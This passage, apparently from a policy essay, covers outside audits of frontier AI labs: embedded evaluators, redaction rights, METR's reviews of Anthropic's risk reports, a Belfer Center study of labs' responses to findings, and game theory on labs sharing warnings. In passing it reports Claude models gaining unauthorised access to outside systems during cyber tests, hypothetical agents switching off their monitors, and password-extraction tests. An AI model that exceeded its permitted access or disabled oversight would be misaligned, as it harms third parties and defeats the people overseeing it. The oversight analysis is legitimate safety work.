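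Nobody has measured how strong this effect is among AI evaluators. METR published its unwelcome finding about Anthropic's warning threshold three weeks after the company announced the embedded team, which is encouraging but is weak evidence of what the same team will write after two years. Continuous assessment, which Charnock and colleagues recommend, gives evaluators time to understand a lab but also to grow attached to it. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI reduce that danger but leave less time to notice what the staff haven't mentioned.

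An evaluator could keep the benefits of a long stay in a lab by rotating some of its people and having a colleague who has never worked there challenge the team's conclusions. That colleague would need to see the evidence, so the lab would have to share its secrets with one more person.

### Leaks and the OpenAI dismissals

Embedded evaluators will see secrets they didn't ask for, on a whiteboard or in a meeting about something else. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs vet and supervise evaluators, seat them away from unrelated work, limit what they can take off site, and require a cooling-off period before they take certain jobs. Seating them apart would also make friendships with staff less likely, but evaluators would miss some of the chance conversations that make working on site useful.

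Auditors' own systems are another weak point. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used it heavily. In May someone probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the intruders saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. These incidents are a good reason to keep a lab's secrets on the lab's own machines. Anthropic provides METR with company hardware, and OpenAI will provide devices for Transluce.

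A lab's staff can also pass information to outsiders without permission. OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety team at the start of October, six weeks before it announced its pilots. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared such information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

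Advocates for whistleblowers see the case differently. The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he already had a settled view of such dismissals.

Both accounts can be true. The researchers may have broken a rule that protects legitimate secrets, and the same rule may keep evidence of danger from people who ought to see it. Much depends on what they shared. A description of a new training method could help a competitor, while a warning that a monitor had failed would be more useful to an auditor.

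OpenAI's recent dismissals of three people over confidential information, whether or not they were justified, could make its staff more reluctant to speak to evaluators. An employee outside Apollo's approved list who wants to report a problem knows that Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can discuss it properly. A lab could reduce this fear by listing in the contract the subjects that any employee may discuss with evaluators without approval, such as incidents, disabled safeguards and pressure to skip tests. It could still require approval for conversations about how it trains its models.

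## Publishing findings and getting them acted on

Suppose an engineer tells an embedded evaluator that her team switched off its monitor for a week. The contract between the lab and the evaluator determines whether the public hears about it, and it is mostly up to the lab whether anything changes.

### Who controls the text

Four contract terms determine what the public learns from an audit. A veto right lets the lab block a report, while a redaction right lets it remove passages. The permitted grounds for redaction limit what it may remove. A disclosure right lets the auditor tell readers that material is missing and whether a conclusion depends on it.

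An auditor might write, "The team training the lab's next model switched off its monitor for a week because it slowed down a new training method." A lab with a veto can prevent this from being published. A lab that can redact anything can delete the sentence and leave a report that looks clean. A lab that can redact only trade secrets can remove the reference to the training method, but must leave in the fact that the monitor was off for a week. If it deletes the whole sentence anyway, an auditor with the right to disclose redactions can write that a passage about monitoring is missing and that the report's conclusion depends on it.

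A lab's veto over publication can mislead readers even if the lab rarely uses it. If a lab commissions ten reviews and blocks the worst three, the public sees seven favourable reviews and doesn't know about the others. Announcing each review before it starts would help, because people would notice if no report appeared. They still couldn't tell whether the auditor had softened a published report to avoid a veto.

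The grounds for redaction matter just as much, because a lab that can remove anything can suppress findings without a veto. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Few readers need to know exactly how to get round a model's safeguards. Redacting commercially sensitive information is more of a problem, because an auditor who checks how a lab trains its models will base many findings on it.

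METR has used disclosure statements for some time. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. None of it affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a single statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR says that none of the four removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from gaps noted in the text. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the claim is specific enough that anyone at the four companies who knew otherwise could contradict it.

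Labs also redact their own risk reports before publishing them, so an outside reviewer may be the only independent reader of the full version. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public version would omit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, includes a summary of the redactions for the public version.

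### Three METR publications about Anthropic

In October and November 2026, METR published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report and its own study of how fast the company's research was speeding up. The terms and redactions differed considerably across the three publications.

| METR publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
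|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto, and redaction of any part | Nothing |
| Review of the automated-research section, 5 November | A private version of the risk report and other unpublished data | Redaction of any non-public information; METR mentions no veto | Unclear how much; METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
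| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information; METR mentions no veto | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments, mainly to clarify the wording and improve a method, but changed none of its conclusions while the company was checking the text.

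The result was good even though the terms were bad. The review was also fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the risk report.

They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced its plans for embedded evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses that METR's embedded team publishes.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of a lab's openness, because a lab that shows an auditor few secrets has little to remove. Anthropic redacted far more from the study for which it had shown METR much more information.

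### The early-warning threshold

METR had already criticised Anthropic's treatment of automated research in May, when it reviewed the same section of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

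METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

By August, that possibility had become the main issue. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

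Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it hid how close the guess was to two, which only someone who had read the private version could have pointed out.

METR found in November that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed its early-warning threshold, even though they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

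### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

For the acceleration study, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they interviewed staff and examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing power used for training, staff numbers and employee surveys. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

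The main public calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single measure of ability. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

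METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, AI assistance would account for about 0.8 of the extra year under this estimate, and other factors for the rest. Those other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

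These results apply to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers and are easy to score. Real research often involves deciding what to work on, and progress there may be slower. This qualification is easily lost in summaries, such as AP (2026), which described the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking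 for.

### What readers have to take on trust

METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence behind them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

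Readers can therefore challenge the calculation based on test scores, but not much of the evidence that persuaded METR. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be its most important finding about the future, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers have to trust that METR considered the right bottlenecks and judged them correctly. METR admits that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, but outsiders can't examine it to consider a different one.

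Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but readers can't confirm it. Unpublished evidence could also be weaker than the auditor who saw it believed.

Anthropic has a serious reason for its redactions. Evidence about what speeds up AI research also shows others how to speed it up, so publishing it could intensify the race that Amodei wants to slow down. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead. The same reason could justify removing the most alarming evidence, because competitors would most like to know what speeds up research the most. There is no sign that Anthropic used its redactions to hide bad news, and it let METR publish conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't welcome.

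Cotra argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement about risk. Cotra works at METR, which now asks readers of its most important study to rely on such judgement. A government body, or an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic or METR, could read the full version and report publicly whether the conclusions follow and whether each redaction fits the stated reason. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but wants Congress to see the full report and supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted passages after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors.

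### Publication terms at OpenAI

Transluce has promised to publish any access requests that OpenAI refuses during its pilot, so readers will learn about evidence the evaluator never saw. METR's table covers evidence that METR saw but couldn't discuss. A good report would include both the refused requests and a table like METR's.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public may learn little from that pilot. It is unclear whether OpenAI can veto reports by any of its four evaluators, or on what grounds it can redact them. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to disclose such terms and labs to actively help them do so. Until OpenAI's evaluators disclose their publication terms, outsiders can judge Anthropic's more easily, partly because METR has already published under them.

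### Whether labs act on findings

The most systematic evidence on whether labs act on published findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

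They then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible hazard under the labs' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

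The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Labs may have fixed some of the 86% of serious problems that are counted as having no response, because a lab counts as not having responded if it fixed a weakness quietly or announced a fix without crediting the outsider who found the problem. Labs sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, for instance when describing a fix would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues report that government testing before release has led developers to fix problems, and the public may never hear about some of those fixes.

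But even if labs had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 would remain, or 43% of the significant findings. The true figure is unknown because labs don't have to respond to findings publicly. The Belfer Center researchers compare this with the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

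Individual cases show that outside review can change what a lab does. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote a second review that anticipated the company's changes, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version accordingly. METR kept its original review public and recommended that readers use it. Otherwise, readers would have seen only the corrected argument and a milder review of it. A better-argued report is still a modest result, since it doesn't make any model safer.

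Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

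Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR didn't discover the fourth incident, but Anthropic might not have found it then if it hadn't had to prepare files for an outsider. The wider search also has a weakness, because Claude may overlook the same things in another Claude model's transcripts as in its own.

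Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026 is the hardest case to interpret. In an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met its safety framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers either observed or expected acceleration. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

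This came five days after METR's two November publications. Cotra had also written that, based on her reading of METR's study and Anthropic's framework, the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Together, these events could suggest that METR forced the company to act.

The timing doesn't prove that METR's work affected the decision, the wording or the date, though it may have. Anthropic knew its own figures long before METR published them, and had already allowed in its private August report that the factor might exceed 2. Its models had also continued to improve since July. A company about to sell shares has a further reason to be frank, because investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing. Anthropic's stated grounds also differ from METR's finding, which was about models that existed in July.

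Anthropic also sets the framework's threshold itself. According to its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the company had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. An auditor therefore needs to check whether a lab has changed a threshold as well as whether it has crossed one. Announcing that a model has crossed a threshold is not in itself a safeguard. By the Belfer Center's standard, Anthropic would still have to name a specific measure it had taken and link it to the finding.

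### How to recognise a strong published audit

A strong published audit has most of these features, and a weak one has few:

- The auditor states whether the lab could veto or redact the report, and on what grounds.
- Where passages are missing, the auditor identifies the conclusions that depend on them.
- Readers can see which documents, systems and people the auditor asked for and didn't get.
- Estimates come with a range and with the results of other reasonable methods.
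- The auditor judges the lab's evidence separately from its conclusion, as METR did in May.
- The lab answers each serious finding publicly by a set date, and an outsider checks the fix.

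## Why competing labs withhold information, and when they share it

Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence from being published because publishing it might have helped other developers move faster. When a lab learns something a competitor would like to know, the lab's decision to share it depends mostly on how useful the information would be to the competitor and how much the lab would lose by sharing it.

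### What sharing costs and what it is worth

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs exchange tests, reports of incidents and near misses, and methods for making models behave as intended. Some of this would reveal almost nothing about how a lab builds its models, but some could reduce the lab's lead. The table roughly ranks what labs could share, starting with what they would lose least by sharing.

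| Information | Example | Cost to the sender | Value to the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack indicators | Accounts and network addresses that a group of hackers used | Very low | High, until the hackers change them |
| Jailbreaks | A prompt that gets round a model's safeguards | Low after a fix; before that, a leak would help attackers | High if the same prompt works on its own model |
| Incidents | An agent that switched off its monitor | Bad publicity and possible lawsuits | High if its own agents could do the same |
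| Test methods | A test of whether a model behaves better when watched | Moderate: months of work, and a rival could use the test to find fault with the sender's models | Saves it those months |
| Safety techniques | A way of training a model to admit mistakes | Moderate to high, since a more reliable model is also a better product | High, for safety and for sales |
| Capability levels | How well an unreleased model does research | High: rivals learn how hard they must push to catch up | Useful for planning, but doesn't make its models safer |
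| Training methods | The data and rewards behind a new model | Very high: part of the lab's lead | Very high, but mostly commercial |

Labs can easily share attack indicators, such as the addresses hackers use, because hackers shut out of one lab may try another, and the information won't help a competitor win customers. Training methods are harder to share because much of the receiver's gain comes at the sender's expense.

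One warning can contain several kinds of information. Suppose a lab finds that its model switches off the monitor because training rewarded it for finishing quickly. The lab could tell competitors about the behaviour with little commercial harm. Describing the reward would help them fix their own training, but would also show them how the lab trains its models. The most useful part of a warning may therefore be the most harmful to the lab commercially, and the lab can easily leave it out.

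Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google, its two main competitors. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reported that this had been going on for several weeks. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies also plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. Through it, they would presumably share test methods and safety practices more than training secrets.

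### A repeated game of warnings

Warning a competitor always has some downside for the sender, so a selfish lab needs a reason to do it. The usual reason is that the competitor may send warnings in return. A small game with invented numbers illustrates when this reason is enough, but nobody has measured these values for real labs.

In each round, two labs each learn of a danger that the other doesn't know about, and each decides whether to warn the other. A warning adds 10 to the receiver's payoff and subtracts 4 from the sender's. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* describes the general form of this game, in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by less than it raises the other player's.

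Suppose each of two labs loses 4 by sending the other a warning and gains 10 by receiving one. If both send warnings, each gains 6 overall. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it loses 4 and the other gains 10. In a single round, a lab does better by 4 if it keeps quiet, whatever the other lab does, so both keep quiet and miss the chance to gain 6 each.

Now suppose the game continues, and each lab sends warnings until the other fails to send one, then stops for good. A lab that keeps quiet saves 4 today but gives up 6 in every later round. If *w* is the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one, those later rounds are worth 6*w* + 6*w*² + 6*w*³ and so on, which adds up to 6*w*/(1 − *w*). Sharing pays if

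6*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 4, which means *w* ≥ 0.4.

Mutual sharing lasts only if both labs meet this condition. The threshold is the sender's loss divided by the receiver's gain. If sharing an attack indicator means a loss of 1 for the sender and a gain of 10 for the receiver, the required weight is only 0.1. For a safety technique with a loss of 8 and the same gain, it is 0.8. If sharing a training method hurts the sender more than it helps the receiver, the exchange isn't worthwhile, however patient the labs are.

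The weight a lab gives to the next round depends on its patience and on the chance that there will be one. Suppose each lab would value the next round at 0.9 of the present one if it were certain to happen. If there is a 20% chance that one lab first gains a decisive lead, and so no longer needs the other's warnings, the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the labs keep sharing. If the chance is 60%, the weight falls to 0.36 and they stop. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) likewise warns that very fast progress could make AI development more like a one-off game. If labs believe Dario Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, they have less reason to maintain each other's goodwill.

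A lab also has less reason to share information when it expects a rival to leave the market, and a known exit date makes this worse. Suppose both labs know that one of them will close after round ten. Neither has a reason to send a warning in round ten, because no reward can follow. Since both will keep quiet in round ten whatever happens in round nine, a warning in round nine brings no reward either, and the same argument applies back to round one. This is why *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* specifies that the repeated game must have "no known last round".

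Even patient labs need some trust to start sharing. At a weight of 0.6, lasting cooperation is worth 6/(1 − 0.6) = 15 to each lab. A lab that never sends warnings gains 10 once from a cooperative rival, which loses 4 before it stops sharing. If *p* is the chance that the other lab will cooperate, sharing is at least as good as withholding when 15*p* − 4(1 − *p*) ≥ 10*p*, or when *p* is at least about 44%. Askell and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to show that, besides trust, cooperation is easier when labs gain more by cooperating, lose less when a rival cheats, gain less by cheating, or lose more when everyone cheats.

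In the game, each lab always notices when the other withholds a warning. This is too optimistic, because a silent competitor may have nothing to report. If labs noticed only half of the withheld warnings, the threshold would rise from 0.4 to about 0.57, and if they noticed a quarter, it would rise to about 0.73. An outside auditor could make sharing easier by checking a lab's incident records for warnings it should have sent.

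### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

Some information may do harm even if sharing it costs nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a race between teams that can finish sooner by neglecting safety. Their model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
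- Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

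Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows even its own capability, all teams choose the same safety level, *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/*μ* per unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of races the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives the formula.

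If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, because they can't win otherwise.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore becomes worthwhile once the leader's safety level exceeds *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can be only that safe. With a lead of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

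For two teams, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the others are even weaker. When teams know each other's capability, two strong teams also take large risks if they are closely matched. If capability varies enough, close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, so this knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The exception is the third row, where enmity is low and capability matters less, and it is safer for the teams to know each other's capability.

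Extra competitors make public knowledge more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the second row rises to 67%.

### When luck also matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They study two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with almost the same choices and payoffs, but they leave room for luck. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, the first state wins with probability

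1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 98% chance when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the larger score always wins and the result is the same as in the older model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, a state gains little by cutting corners, since luck may undo its advantage, and a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble. The two papers therefore reach different results because they make different assumptions about whether a small lead settles the race.

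Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles but offered no proof. The US Air Force believed America was far behind, and America built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the space race was close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't test it.

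It is unclear how much a small lead in the race between AI labs matters. Askell and colleagues point out that the race may have no finish line, in which case a small lead today decides little and openness about capabilities could calm competitors. But if labs believe that the first to automate AI research will leave the rest behind, they will treat a small lead as decisive. News that a rival is close could then make them less careful, just when outsiders would most want to know how strong each lab's models are.

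Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, both sides take less care, because each controls less of the total risk. This is worrying because AI labs are already in this position. A lab that is losing the race could still have an accident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

Both papers are about knowledge of capabilities. Competitors can learn little about who is ahead from a warning about hackers or a failed monitor, so neither paper gives labs a good reason to withhold such a warning.

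### Free-riding

Companies that defend their computers against hackers have faced a similar problem for decades. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that can each learn from the other's security work. They proved that sharing lowers both firms' expected costs, but found that both share nothing if each can choose how much to share.

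In the model, firms withhold security information even though sharing it has no direct cost to the sender. Suppose each firm would spend 100 on security by itself, and when a firm shares what it learns, half of its spending also protects the other. If both share, each needs to spend only about 67 to be as safe as before. If the first firm stops sharing but the second continues, the second has to spend 100 again, while the first still benefits from the second's work and spends only 50. The second firm gains nothing by continuing to share, and if it stops too, both are back at 100.

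So an AI lab may keep quiet about a new test, hoping that its competitors will do more testing of their own and publish the results. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that both gain by preventing those losses. That would be hard to copy in AI, because someone would have to measure the damage from each accident.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) is more optimistic. In its model, when one firm shares more, the other wants to share more too, and sharing is most valuable between firms with similar products. Gordon and colleagues looked only at the costs of security and hacking, whereas Gal-Or and Ghose assumed that better security also attracts customers and eases price competition. Frontier labs sell similar products, so this could apply to them, depending on how customers respond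 to an accident. If customers lose confidence in AI generally, every lab gains by preventing accidents at the others. If they switch to a competitor, that competitor gains from the accident and has less reason to send a warning.

### Lawsuits, reputation and attackers

Labs also worry about what happens to a warning after they send it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* explains that companies keep attacks secret partly because they fear a fall in sales or share price and legal trouble, including under antitrust law.

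A written warning to another lab is evidence of what the sender knew and when. If the sender's agents later damage someone's systems, the victim's lawyers could use the warning in court. The lab that receives it also takes a risk, because it can no longer claim it didn't know about the danger. But a prompt warning could also help the sender show that it acted responsibly. A lab that can't tell which effect will be stronger may find it easier to say nothing.

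The risk of a shareholder lawsuit gives managers a reason to disclose a serious problem publicly. But if they privately warn a competitor first, the warning could be evidence that they took the problem seriously before they told investors. They could avoid creating that evidence by telling everyone at once or by telling no one.

How reporting an incident affects a lab's reputation depends on whether other labs report theirs. Gal-Or and Ghose note that reporting a security breach can show customers that a firm takes security seriously, but it can also drive them away. If only one lab reports incidents, it may look like the most dangerous lab even if it is only the most honest. A lab that expects the others not to report therefore has a good reason not to report either.

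The most defensible reason for secrecy is the fear of helping attackers. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a hacker intercepted a report about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted it on a public mailing list. The report came from CERT, an American centre that collects reports of such flaws. A leak is most dangerous before anyone has fixed the flaw. That risk justifies limiting who receives a jailbreak and delaying publication, but not leaving other labs exposed to the same attack.

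Smaller competitors may also suspect a leading lab's motives when it calls for openness. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics see Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI's call nine days later for international technical standards, as partly an attempt to entrench the leaders. Mills writes for a small news site, but the concern is reasonable. A large lab can more easily afford the staff to write reports and run required tests, and if every lab must disclose its capabilities, the leader learns who is catching up. One way to judge such an appeal is by what the leader gives up first. Anthropic gave METR access before any rule required it, which counts in its favour. Its case would be stronger if it also shared safety techniques that help it sell its models.

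### The race to the top

Staff and customers may reward a lab for sharing information even if its competitors give nothing in return. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, point out that companies consist of people who care what their products do to the world. They also note that drug companies gain from being first too but don't routinely neglect safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them.

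Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the hopeful version of competition between labs a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Safety techniques can also spread through publication, since other labs are then free to adopt them.

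As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he supports it with his own experience rather than figures. He concedes that competition can also lower safety standards, and that the strategy works best for the leading lab, whose progress speeds up the whole field. A lab that tries to lead so that it can set a good example may therefore make the competition more dangerous.

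Embedded evaluation offers some support for his view. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to host evaluators the day Anthropic made it, but the terms OpenAI later set were much narrower. Competitors can copy the part of a practice that recruits and journalists notice and leave out the more burdensome part. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about customers, who usually can't tell how safe an AI system is and so can't reward the safer one.

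Public praise also encourages labs to share some kinds of information more than others. A lab can attract recruits by publishing a clever safety technique, even one that helps its competitors. It is less likely to attract them by admitting that its agents ran without a monitor for two months, and if it warns a competitor privately, recruits won't hear about it.

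## Letting a rival lab test your models

A lab that can test a competitor's models can look for faults itself instead of waiting for the competitor to admit them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, in what OpenAI (2025) called the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

### The 2025 exercise

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. They have said little about how they reached the agreement. They ran the tests in June and early July, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

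Each lab relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models because they would have interrupted the tests. The models kept the refusal behavior they had learned in training. OpenAI accessed Claude through the public API.

OpenAI first tested whether models follow their developer's instructions when a user tries to persuade them not to. In one test, the instructions contained a password, and simulated users tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3, when users pushed a model over several messages to break a developer's rule.

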